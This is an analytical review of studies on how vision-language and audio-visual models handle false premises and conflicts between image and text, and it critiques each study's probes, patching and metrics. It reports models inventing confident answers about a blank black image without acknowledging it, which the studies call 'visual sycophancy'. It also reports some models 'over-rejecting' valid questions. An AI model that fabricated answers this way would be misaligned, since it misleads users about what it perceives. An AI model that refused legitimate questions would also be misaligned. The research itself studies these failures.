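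One clip shows a man in a dark suit, a younger man in a maroon polo shirt and a woman in a red dress in a doorway. The true version of the question asks what colour the woman's dress is when the man in the suit faces the younger man in the maroon shirt. The false version changes only the colour of the shirt, to blue. Options A to D are black, blue, white and red. Option E is "The visual detail in the question is incorrect", and option F is the equivalent for sound. The correct answer is D for the true version and E for the false one. In the matching pair about sound, a "delicate string melody" becomes a "loud drumbeat", and the correct answer changes to F.

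The false detail about the shirt doesn't change the answer, because the dress is red either way. A model that answers D to the false version may have ignored the slip, as a helpful person might. This would not count as a conflict under the coloured-shapes study's definition. Nguyen and colleagues accept that rejection is not the only reasonable response, but note that the model could always choose E or F. They also tried asking the model about the premise directly.

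AI models wrote the questions from machine-made descriptions of the clips. The team checked all 2,000 questions against the films and corrected 63.

### What the models answered

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and at most 6.6% of the false audio ones. Four of them never rejected a false audio premise. OmniVinci correctly answered 75.4% of the visual questions with true premises but rejected only 6.6% of the false visual premises. Shuffling the six options made little difference to most models, although Video-SALMONN-2's rejections of false audio premises rose from zero to 15.9%.

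The failure is not explained by trouble finding the right moment in a long clip. When the team cut each video to the ten seconds that contain the answer, MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved from 56.6% to 77.2% on true visual questions, but it rejected 5.4% of false ones, down from 9.0%.

Warning the models that the premise might be wrong raised OLA's rejection rate for false visual premises only from 6.8% to 10.6%, but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 16.0% to 40.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on true premises fell by six points. The paper calls the failure "prompt-resistant", which is too strong for Qwen2.5-Omni.

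In the most direct test of reporting, models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to whether the visual description in the question was accurate. Seven of the eight models had an average accuracy across true and false premises of 50.1% to 54.4%, and the eighth, Qwen3-Omni, reached 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-Omni answered TRUE about 95% of the time for both kinds of premise. When the prompt also requested a short explanation, this bias reversed and the model answered FALSE to most questions of both kinds, but its average accuracy was still only 54.9%.

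### Probes beside behaviour

For each open model, the team trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish false premises from true ones, using the hidden states at the last token of the six-option prompt. They kept all four questions about a clip together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not benefit from recognising the clip.

The best-known figure from these tests, 86%, is for visual premises in Qwen2.5-Omni. The probe had to separate 500 false visual questions from all 1,000 true questions, including those about sound. Always answering "true" would score 67%, so the 86% is less impressive than it looks. A stricter probe had to separate 500 false visual questions from 500 true ones, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows both probes' accuracy for visual questions, in per cent. The last column gives the stricter probe's accuracy after the team removed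 information about the question's wording.

| Model | True premise: correct answer | False premise: rejected | Probe | Stricter probe | Wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 6.8 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 6.6 | 84.4 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 16.0 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 9.0 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 9.0 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 76.7 |
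| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 16.2 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 13.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 94.0 | – | – | – |

The stricter probe is the better match for the TRUE/FALSE test, although the prompts differ. A probe on OLA's hidden states was right 82.8% of the time, whereas OLA's answers to the direct question were right 54.4% of the time on average.

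Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is an outlier because its probe was almost perfect by the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to raw encoder outputs that are trivially easy to separate. But both versions of a question come with the same clip, so the encoder outputs should be identical. An unnoticed difference in how the software fed the two versions to the model seems a more likely cause, so this model's probe results are best set aside.

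### How much the wording gives away

The last token's hidden state also contains information about the question's wording, and the wording alone reveals many of the false premises. A simple classifier given only the questions' weighted word counts (TF-IDF), and not the films, correctly labeled 73.4% of the visual questions and 71.4% of the audio questions as true or false.

The published examples suggest how this is possible. The true details come from the film, but an AI model chose the false ones. In all of the paper's three visual examples, the false detail is "blue", replacing maroon, yellow and brown. The instructions to the question-writing model also used a change from red to blue as their example. A classifier that labelled "blue" as false would get all three right. The coloured-shapes study guarded against this shortcut by testing its probe on colours not used in training.

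To find out how much of the probe's accuracy came from wording, the team used *residualised* probes. The procedure has four steps:

1. A text model called Sentence-BERT turns each question into a vector e of 384 numbers that summarises its meaning.
2. Ridge regression learns a matrix W that predicts this vector from the hidden state: e ≈ Wh.
3. The team removes from each hidden state every direction that W uses, h′ = h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are those directions.
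4. A new probe tries to distinguish true from false premises using only h′.

The third step is the same kind of erasure that Steinberg and Gal applied to text directions, but it can remove up to 384 directions at once. The team fitted W on the training clips alone, so the test clips could not affect the removal.

Excluding Baichuan, the residualised probes still classified 76.7% to 80.7% of the visual questions correctly, 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points more than the word-counting classifier's 73.4%. The remaining signal is therefore probably real but modest. Not all of the probes' accuracy should be credited to a comparison with the film, because the procedure removes only what Sentence-BERT captures. A classifier using Sentence-BERT reached just 66.8% on visual questions, so some of the word information behind the 73.4% may survive the removal. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger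 text-only classifier could narrow the margin further. Running the same models on the questions without the clips and training probes on those hidden states would be another useful control.

The audio probes give no clear evidence of a signal beyond the wording. Leaving Baichuan aside again, the residualised audio probes scored 65.0% to 69.5%, below the 71.4% from word counts. The paper says this is true of "several" models, but its figures show it for all seven. Even before residualisation, the stricter audio probes scored at most 70.4%.

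The visual probes also don't show that a model has identified the wrong detail, because they might detect only that the question seems implausible for the clip.

Some of the signal appears to reach the output. The team ranked the six options by the models' scores. In the seven models that rarely reject, the correct rejection option came second for 23.0% of the false premises, compared with 15.2% for the same option on the matching true ones. Random ranking would put it second 16.7% of the time. The effect is small, so the second-ranked option would be a poor guide to whether a premise is false.

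### Two models that reject far more often

Qwen3-Omni rejected 72.8% of false visual premises and 23.6% of false audio ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only proprietary model in the study, rejected 94.0% and 48.6%. But both models had low accuracy when the premise was true. Qwen3-Omni scored 40.6% on visual questions and 46.6% on audio questions, and Gemini scored 50.2% and 53.8%. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "over-rejection".

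Both models still rejected false premises more often than true ones. Gemini rejected 94.0% of the false visual questions. It answered 50.2% of the true ones correctly, so it can have rejected at most 49.8% of them, a difference of at least 44 points. The same calculation gives a difference of at least 13 points for Qwen3-Omni. The models may have rejected some true premises because the detail in question wasn't visible in any frame they received, since they were given only 50 frames per clip, or one every 1.2 to 6 seconds.

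Qwen3-Omni's result also depends on the order of the options. When the team shuffled them, its rejections of false visual premises fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, and its accuracy on true ones rose from 40.6% to 52.6%. Models from the Qwen family generated the questions, so familiarity with their style may also have helped Qwen3-Omni.

### Feeding the probe's verdict into the answer

To test whether the signal is useful, Nguyen and colleagues raised the scores of the two rejection options when a probe detected a likely false premise. They call this method *probe-guided logit adjustment*.

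They first train a small neural network on 500 of the 2,000 questions to estimate the probability P that a premise is false. Next, they compute the gap Δ between the model's highest score for an answer from A to D and its higher score for E or F. They then add the following boost to the scores of E and F:

boost = σ(γ(Pᵖ − α)) · (sΔ + δ)

The function σ, also used in logistic regression, acts as a gate that opens further as P rises. The constants γ, p and α determine where and how sharply it opens, while s and δ determine the size of the boost. A final correction compensates for any general preference for E or F.

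Suppose the model gives D a score of 10, E a score of 4 and F a score of 3, so that Δ = 6. With γ = 2, p = 1, α = 0.5, s = 1 and δ = 5, all among the values the team tried, the full boost is 11. If the probe estimates a 90% probability of a false premise, the gate lets through 69% of the boost, which raises E to 11.6 and changes the answer from D to E. At 10%, the gate lets through 31%, E rises only to 7.4, and the answer remains D.

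The team measured the effect by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true premises and on false ones. Across the eight models, balanced accuracy rose from 38.0% to 53.0%. Accuracy on false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on true premises fell from about 65% to 52%. When the team limited the loss on true premises to three percentage points per model, balanced accuracy still rose by 9.9 points, and with a limit of one point it rose by 5.4.

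The 15-point gain is weaker evidence that the probe's output helps than the smaller gains under a strict limit. A rule that rejected every question, answering E for questions about sights and F for questions about sounds, would have a balanced accuracy of 50% without using the clips, already 12 points above the unadjusted average. Some results are also inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues write that the adjustment improved Qwen3-Omni on true premises as well, but their breakdown shows its accuracy on true audio questions falling from 46.6% to 21.4%.

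### Could the model have used the signal itself?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is acting on the mismatch signal, not encoding it. The adjustment gives only limited support for this, because any reasonably accurate classifier could supply the verdict. Except for Baichuan's, the probes behind the adjustment were 70% to 72% accurate, and they used the original hidden states, which still included information about the wording. Word counts did about as well on visual and audio questions taken separately. A text-only classifier might therefore produce similar gains without any information from the film, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The gain also doesn't simply follow the probe's accuracy, since Baichuan's probe was 97% accurate but its gain was the smallest, at 6.7 points.

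Even if the probe detects a mismatch signal, the adjustment does not show that the model could use that signal unaided. Researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and wrote a rule that uses its output to raise the scores for E and F. This step bypasses the model's later layers. To test whether those layers can use the signal, the researchers would have to strengthen it in the hidden states, then check whether the model rejects more false premises without rejecting more true ones.

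Related experiments on correct answers, rather than mismatches, gave mixed evidence. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that three VLMs made when asked whether an object was in a photograph. In 68% to 91% of these errors, Zhang could read the right answer from the middle layers with the logit lens. But when Zhang replaced middle-layer hidden states with ones from a run where the correct answer was the opposite, the model's answer almost never changed.

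Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different intervention in *Encoded but Unused*. They increased attention to the object in question, such as a traffic light whose colour the model had got wrong. This corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found evidence of the right answer in the hidden states as when it had not. The model's own layers produced the corrected answers once the intervention directed attention to the right part of the image.

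### A black image: three measures and four outcomes

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open VLMs 1,000 questions about photographs, covering object positions, counting, general knowledge and whether an object was present. Each model answered each question once with the photograph and once with a black image of the same size, which removed all the visual evidence. The only conflict in the second case is that the question refers to something the image doesn't show. Given the black image and asked what is prohibited near a round road sign with a red cross on a blue background, Llama-3.2-11B described a European "No Entry" sign.

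The first of their three measures, *latent anomaly detection* (LAD), tests whether the black image registers. Hong and Quan wrote six sentences such as "The image is completely black." and calculated how likely the model was to produce each one. If S(a | image, Q) is the average log-probability per token of sentence a after question Q, then

LAD = maxₐ [S(a | black, Q) − S(a | photo, Q)]

They count the black image as registered if LAD is above 1.5. At that value, each token of the sentence is on average about 4.5 times as likely with the black image as with the photograph, so a six-token sentence is about 8,000 times as likely. The sentence may still be very improbable, because LAD measures only the increase.

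The second measure, the *visual necessity score*, tests whether the image affects the model's predictions. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities p for the next token with the photograph and the probabilities q with the black image:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

The score is the average of D over the 30% of response positions where D is highest. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% with the photograph to 10% with the black image, and "no" is the only alternative, D is about 1.76. If it falls only to 70%, D is about 0.12. Hong and Quan set the threshold at 1.0.

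For the third measure, a language model judges whether the VLM committed to an answer or refused. Together, the three measures sort each of the 9,000 model-question pairs into one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Black image registers | Predictions change | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | no | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | yes | no | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | yes | yes | invents an answer | 28.1% |
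| Robust refusal | yes | yes | refuses or mentions the black image | 47.8% |

"Visual sycophancy" is a misleading name, since no user puts any pressure on the model. Hong and Quan say they mean only that the model gives the kind of answer a user would expect even though it has registered the black image. The 28.1% figure depends on the threshold for the visual necessity score. It would be 35.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and 14.7% at 2.0.

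Hong and Quan also trained linear probes to distinguish runs with a black image from runs with a photograph. At their best layer, these probes were at least 99% accurate in every model. The task is easy because a probe can recognise a black image without any information about the question, so the result doesn't show a mismatch signal. They claim only that the hidden states register the missing image, and they did not test whether this information affects the answer.

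### Refusals that counted as failures

The first four versions of the paper reported very different results, with visual sycophancy in 75.9% of pairs and robust refusal in none, because of the rule that separated these two outcomes. Hong and Quan counted a model's response as an invention if its average log-probability was higher than that of a prepared refusal sentence, without checking the response's content.

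The difference was positive for all but one of the 6,828 pairs that passed the first two tests, even when the response was a refusal. The models chose the most probable token at each step, so their own wording nearly always scores higher than a sentence someone else wrote. A model might respond that the image is completely black and contains no visible content, and the rule would count this as a failure because it scored higher than the shorter "The image is completely black." The rule mislabelled 4,299 refusals in this way. Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer to only 1.1% of the questions with a black image, but the old rule classed 98.9% of its pairs as visual sycophancy.

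The corrected version recalculates the results using the judge's verdict on the response, without repeating any experiments. Across the nine models, the correlation between accuracy on the photographs and the share of visual sycophancy changed from +0.60 to −0.65, so the more accurate models tended to invent less.

The old rule probably also affected an attempt to fix the problem through training. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to photographs over its responses to black images, using pairs that the old rule had labelled as sycophancy. Afterwards, the model invented answers for 99.7% of the black images, up from 45.8%. Hong and Quan suggest that it memorised the preferred text without learning to use the image. But about two-thirds of this model's "sycophantic" responses in the main experiment were refusals, so if the training data were similar, the training directly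 discouraged the model from refusing. Its average LAD rose from 3.85 to 9.04, so the black image registered more strongly by that measure even as the refusals disappeared.

### Invented answers with no sign of the blank

Two people unconnected to the research read 150 of the responses without seeing the models' names or scores. For 25 responses in the visual sycophancy group, they agreed on both the form of the answer and whether it acknowledged the black image. Of these, 20 (80%) gave a direct answer with no sign that the image was blank, so a reader could not have known from the response that the black image had registered. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

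Models differed greatly in how often they invented answers. Visual sycophancy accounted for 71.8% of the pairs from Pixtral-12B but 4.3% of those from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an older model that often refused. Within the same generation, larger models showed more visual sycophancy. Its share rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2-Vision. In Qwen2.5-VL, robust refusal also rose, from 46.9% to 55.2%, because the larger model relied far less on language shortcuts.

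The newer Qwen3-VL models almost always refused, with robust refusal in 92.7% of pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version and 98.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds) explain the improvement, but they cannot separate the effect of these changes from that of other changes between the two generations.

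But a black image is an extreme case, and the improvement is smaller when the image shows something else. Hong and Quan also paired each question with an unrelated photograph that contained none of the objects the question mentioned. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote as if a missing object were present in 14.3% of these cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 12.2%. The smaller model did far worse with contradictory text, both in *CLASH* and on Shalankin's street photographs.

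## Correct visual answers that are overturned before the output

Hong and Quan tested whether a model registers that the image is missing, not whether it has worked out the right answer. Other researchers have looked for the right answer and report that it often ranks first in a model's middle layers, but that a wrong answer ranks first by the last layer. It is less clear whether the early right answer comes from the image, and whether the model uses it.

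### A yellow banana described as brown

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *SIGNPOST-Bench*, call this pattern "late-layer textual override" in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*. Their dataset, Conflict-VQA, has 5,969 samples. Each pairs a photograph with a question about an activity or about an object's presence, colour, number, position or other attribute. The misleading text is in the prompt. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a true passage and a false one, each three to five sentences long, that differ in a single claim. In one pair, the true passage describes a man's hair as gray and the false one as blonde. Two researchers checked every sample.

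To study the hidden states, Li and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all five trials with the true passage. This left 2,506 questions for LLaVA-1.6 and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL. They argue that this filter excludes failures of perception, but a model could pass it by reading the answer in the true passage and ignoring the photograph. Asking the questions with only the photograph would have been a better filter.

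They then applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins, and compared the two answers at every layer:

MDR = log [ P(visual answer) / P(textual answer) ]

If the visual answer, "yellow", has a probability of 20% and its rival, "brown", has 5%, the modal dominance ratio (MDR) is log 4, or about 1.4. It would be the same at 0.02% and 0.005%. A positive MDR therefore means that the visual answer is more probable than its rival, but not necessarily that it is the model's most probable word.

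On questions where LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the image, the average ratio was positive at every layer. On questions where the model followed the false passage, the average ratio was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones.

In the main example, the photograph shows a yellow banana next to brown donuts, and the passage describes the banana as brown. LLaVA-1.6 answers "brown". The ratio peaks around layer 15 of 32. "Yellow" ranks above "brown" starting in the shallow layers, and by layers 19 to 21 it ranks first in the whole vocabulary. After layer 21, "brown" ranks first and "yellow" falls to about tenth.

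Li and colleagues conclude that the model correctly encoded the banana's colour and then failed to preserve it. But most bananas are yellow, so "yellow" could lead in the middle layers even without the photograph. The same problem may affect much of the dataset, because the true answer will often be the more typical one. Running the model on the question and the false passage without the photograph would show how much of the early lead depends on the image.

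### The direction of the shift and the correction

For each question, the team located the *transition layer*, where the lens's probabilities change most abruptly from one layer to the next, and averaged the ratio before and after it. The ratio fell across the transition in 85% of the cases where LLaVA-1.6 followed the false passage, and it rose or held steady in 89% of the cases where the model followed the image.

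The direction of the shift is a weaker predictor than these figures suggest, because the groups are defined by the final answer. If the model ends up answering "brown", the ratio must be negative at the last layer, so a ratio that starts out positive must fall. A fall from −1 to −3 also counts towards the 85%, so the visual answer may have been ahead in fewer than 85% of the failures.

Li and colleagues use the transition layer to correct answers, without retraining the model or knowing which answer is right. Let c be the probability of the leading word at the transition layer, and r the fraction of that probability that remains at the output (at most 1). The correction mixes the two layers' scores:

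λ = c(1 − r)

new scores = (1 − λ) × last-layer scores + λ × transition-layer scores

If "yellow" has a probability of 80% at the transition layer and 8% at the output, r is 0.1 and λ is 0.72, so the transition layer supplies 72% of the mixture. If "yellow" is still at 80% at the output, λ is zero and the output is unchanged.

The table gives accuracy on all of Conflict-VQA, in per cent, when each model picks its most probable word at every step.

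| Model | True passage | False passage | False passage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

InstructBLIP had the largest gain in the tests, 9.4 points, on a separate set of yes/no questions with false context. For LLaVA-1.6, a fixed layer at 75% of the depth gave half the gain of the transition layer, so the useful layer seems to vary from question to question.

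Undoing the false passage's influence cannot be the only reason the correction helps. The false passage lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 2.5 points, and the correction raised it by 5.7, making the model more accurate with a false passage than it had been with a true one. The correction also raised every model's score on POPE, where no text contradicts the photograph. LLaVA-1.6's F1 score, for instance, rose from 85.4 to 88.2. Mixing in scores from an earlier layer apparently improves these models' answers more generally.

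### A blue banana and no misleading text

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used pictures in which the right answer is the unusual one. For example, the model has to name the colour of a blue banana. Neither the image nor the prompt contains misleading text, and the rival answer, "yellow", comes from what the model has learned about bananas. They tested ten VLMs of up to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures with altered colours and 727 with reversed size relations.

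They also tracked the two answers across layers with the logit lens. In this case the expected answer tends to lead first, and "blue" overtakes it later. The average crossover for colour came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. This strengthens the doubt about the yellow banana. If middle layers tend to favour the expected answer, "yellow" would lead there for a yellow banana too, and its lead would be weak evidence that the model had read the colour from the photograph.

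The team then tested whether models that answer "yellow" had encoded the blue less strongly. They measured the distance between a model's hidden states for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, at 75% of the depth of the crossover. The average distance when models gave the image's colour was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when they gave the expected colour. Six of the ten models showed no significant difference, and three of the other four had larger distances when they gave the expected colour. Linear probes also detected the visual attribute from a tenth of the way through the network, with about the same confidence whichever answer the model gave.

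Distance is a crude measure because it reflects any difference between the two pictures, including traces of the editing. The team acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

The grouping into successes and failures may also count some correct answers as failures. It is based on which answer has the higher score at the last layer, which puts 43% of the pictures among the failures for InternVL2. Yet InternVL2 was 83.6% accurate on the 293 pictures that the team later used to test a remedy. A model that begins with "The banana is" may give the right colour a few words later, which could explain the difference. If so, many of the supposed failures were correct answers, and it is unsurprising that their encoding looks like that of the successes.

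The paper's best-known figures come from comparing its seven smaller models. Their success rate correlated at 0.847 with the average gap between the two answers' final scores, and at only 0.198 with encoding strength. The high correlation is expected almost by definition, since a success is a case in which that gap is positive. The low one is hard to interpret because the distances used to measure encoding strength range from 3.8 in one model to 178.6 in another, and part of that range may only reflect the scale of each model's activations. Seven models are also too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. The comparison within each model is better evidence that failures are not simply cases of weak encoding.

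### Replacing the whole picture or only the last token

To test whether the hidden states around the crossover affect the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on the blue banana and inserted hidden states from the run with the yellow one. When they replaced the states of all tokens at one layer, 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the image's colour to the expected one. Replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect in most models. Replacing only the text tokens' states switched at most 2% of the answers, and replacing only the last token's state switched 0% to 1%.

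The inserted states come from a picture of a yellow banana, for which "yellow" is correct. The switch therefore shows that image tokens still carry the colour at that layer and that later layers use it. It does not show how the model resolves a conflict between the colour in the image and the expected colour, although the team treats the large effect as causal evidence about this. No answer switched from "yellow" to "blue", but this means little because nothing blue was inserted.

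Replacing the last token's state around the crossover (last-token patching) rarely changes the answer, even though the competition between "blue" and "yellow" is measured at that token. Later layers evidently read the colour from the image tokens again, so the answer is not yet settled when one word leads at the last token halfway through the network.

The remedy was to add to every token a vector that points from the hidden states for ordinary pictures towards those for altered ones. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models, and a version based on sparse features raised it by 2.0 to 3.8. In InternVL2, both worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect around the crossover. The advantage of intervening in early layers is somewhat at odds with the claim that encoding is not the problem, since a stronger visual signal seems to correct some answers.

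*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* also tests misleading text, using CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of controlled images paired with contradictory statements. LLaVA-1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of the conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. According to the logit lens, LLaVA's answer settles in the middle layers, whereas Qwen's leading answer flips sharply in the late layers. The late reversal is therefore not a general pattern, although "middle" and "late" may partly overlap, since the reversal in Li and colleagues' example comes about two-thirds of the way through LLaVA-1.6.

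Replacing the output of the per-token MLPs in the layers where the model commits to an answer changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The MLPs enforced language-based expectations only when a conflicting statement had activated them. The paper calls them a context-dependent amplifier that is necessary but not sufficient for the effect.

These results are the most direct evidence that late processing can favour the text, at least in Qwen. But this doesn't explain every text-following answer, because about three-quarters of LLaVA's were unchanged by the replacement. As with other patching, a changed answer could mean either that the original MLPs suppressed the visual answer or that they strengthened the textual one.

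### A readable answer that patching does not move

Zhang reached the opposite conclusion about causal use, and Hong and Quan cite that result as a reason to be cautious about their own probes. Depending on the model, the right answer had led at some middle layer for 68% to 91% of the POPE questions answered incorrectly.

Zhang then replaced hidden states at the first token, the last image token or the last text token, one position at a time. No replacement at a single layer and position corrected more than one of about 50 errors. Zhang also ran 12,600 tests on individual attention heads in Qwen, and none corrected an answer. One head in layer 20 of InternVL3 had an effect, but it attends to its own position and doesn't directly promote "yes" or "no". Zhang concludes that the right answer is readable in the middle layers but has no causal effect on the model's final answer.

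If this is right, it undermines the idea of an override, because later layers can hardly override a signal that would not have affected the answer anyway. However, the patching test had little chance of succeeding. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang inserted a hidden state from a photograph for which the model had correctly answered "no", then checked whether the answer became "yes". Both runs lead to "no", so there is little reason to expect a "yes", whatever the middle layers do. Zhang reasonably chose donors with the opposite correct answer so that a patch could not succeed just by copying the donor's answer, but this also removed the most likely way for a patch to correct the error.

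Another weakness is that Zhang patched one position at a time. In the blue-banana study, patching only the last token had almost no effect, even where replacing all the tokens changed most answers. Zhang's result therefore doesn't show that the information is unused throughout the network.

There is also reason to doubt that the middle layers contained the right answer. "Yes" led at some middle layer in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", while "no" led in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". A general leaning towards "yes" in the middle layers would produce this pattern without any information about the photograph. The 68% to 91% would then mostly reflect the share of each model's errors that were wrong "no" answers. Checking how often "yes" leads at the same layers before a correct "no" would test this explanation.

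Even so, Zhang's warning that a model may not use an answer that can be read from its layers also applies to Li and colleagues' work. Zhang tried a similar correction, adding middle-layer scores to LLaVA's output. It changed 85.9% of the answers in the category where the middle layers had favoured the right answer and none in the category where the model had followed its usual bias. Zhang assigned these categories knowing the right answers. A signal can therefore be useful for correcting a model from outside even if patching finds no sign that the model uses it. The probe's verdict was similarly useful in the film-clip study's logit adjustment.

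Veikherman and colleagues avoid one of these problems by reading an object's colour, material or shape from the image tokens that cover it. The question cannot influence these tokens, so a model's bias towards answering "yes" could not produce the result. Their probe checks whether the right value, such as "red", ranks above the alternatives across the layers. They estimate that the necessary visual evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

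They also calculate a lower bound in case the probe is wrong. They blur or cover the object and count how often the probe then finds no evidence. If the probe finds none in 30% of the original errors and in 80% after blurring, the evidence was present in at least

1 − 0.30 / 0.80 = 62.5%

of the errors, provided the probe misses at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as it does after blurring. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

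This is better evidence that models fail to use what they encode, particularly because directing attention to the object corrected these errors twice as often as it corrected others. But the unused information is in the image tokens and may never have reached the position where the answer forms. If so, there was no correct answer to overturn.

### Weighing two sources

A model can also reach the text's answer without abandoning an earlier one, by adding up the evidence from the image and the text. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this on 2,765 questions, each with an image and a typed passage that support different answers. They examined only the models' output probabilities, not their hidden states.

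For each question, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer in four conditions: with neither source, with the passage alone, with the image alone and with both. The log-odds with neither source are the prior, π. Subtracting π from the passage-only and image-only values gives the evidence from each source, e_T and e_V. The proposed rule for the log-odds with both sources is

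s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

where β_T and β_V are the weights that the model gives to text and image.

In the banana example, with invented numbers, the prior is −1 because "yellow" is the more likely colour, the passage contributes +6 in favour of "brown", and the image contributes −2. If the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for the image, s = 3.6 − 2 − 1 = 0.6. That gives "brown" a probability of about 65%, even though the model gives more weight to the image.

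The team varied the evidence by blurring the images and replacing words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the two weights on questions with at most one damaged source, then predicted the answers to new questions with both sources damaged. The rule accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and for 69% in Gemma 3 4B. A rule that follows only the more confident source did much worse. When the team instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant, the original weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones.

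With undamaged inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. This is to be expected, because the passage states its answer, while the model has to work out the other answer from the picture. The weights didn't always favour text. Qwen3.5 and GLM gave text only 0.53 to 0.68 times the weight of the image, Gemma treated the two about equally, and Qwen2.5-VL gave text more weight on most of the data. The "blind faith in text" described by Deng and colleagues may therefore result more from the strength of the text than from excessive trust in it.

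A third of the questions are about scanned documents, so their visual evidence is itself rendered text. On these, Qwen3.5 favoured the image's answer at first, but slight blurring made it favour the typed passage. The experiment doesn't cover cases where a written word contradicts an object in the same image.

The rule describes which answer a model will favour, but not how its layers produce that answer. Barua and colleagues scored only the two candidate answers, so their results also don't show whether a model would report the disagreement.

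### What "override" would have to mean

The evidence-weighing rule is compatible with a late reversal, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state and evidence can accumulate gradually. Suppose "yellow" has 5 units of support and "brown" has 3 by layer 20, and later layers add 4 units to "brown" as evidence from the passage arrives. "Brown" then wins 7 to 5. The logit lens would show "yellow" leading and then losing, although no layer removed support for it or reversed a decision.

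"Override" would be a better word if later layers actively reduced the support for "yellow" because of the passage. MDR can't show whether they do, because the ratio falls whether support for "yellow" shrinks or support for "brown" grows. In the banana example, "yellow" dropped to about tenth place, so words other than "brown" also overtook it. That hints at suppression, but it is a single example. Comparing each answer's score separately with that of a neutral colour, such as "green", would make it clearer which change occurred.

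Li and colleagues also write that the visual information "does not survive to the output". In the blue-banana models, however, the probes were still almost perfect near the last layer. The leading answer changes there, but the losing answer can remain readable.

Neither account requires a mismatch signal, nor do the router heads in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* "Yellow" and "brown" can compete without the model comparing them, just as the object and the word can in CLIP. With MDR, the researchers make the comparison themselves by dividing one probability by the other.

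The evidence-weighing study indirectly tests whether models respond to the strength of a conflict. If a model detected a strong conflict and gave one source less weight as a result, the effect of the passage would depend on how strongly the image contradicted it. Barua and colleagues added a term for this interaction, β_I e_T e_V, but it barely improved the predictions. The test isn't conclusive, because every question in their data involves a conflict, so the weights could already include a response that is the same for all conflicts. But it gives no sign that the models' preferences depend on a signal of how large the mismatch is.

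Li and colleagues' correction doesn't detect a mismatch either. Its strength, λ, rises whenever a confident word loses probability between the transition layer and the output, whatever the reason. Conflict-VQA could support a proper test because it has a true and a false passage for every question. A researcher could train a consistency probe on these pairs and add photographs of brown bananas so that the probe can't rely on the wording alone. If the mismatch signal were just as strong when the model answered "brown" as when it answered "yellow", the model would have registered the contradiction in both cases, whichever answer had led at layer 20.

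## Conflict signals during long chains of reasoning

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, a text that works towards the answer step by step. The model can use the trace to point out that the text and the image disagree, but this makes an internal conflict signal harder to interpret. While a model is writing that the description mentions a bus but the image shows a tram, its hidden states will contain information about the conflict. Such a signal is unreported only if the trace doesn't already express the disagreement.

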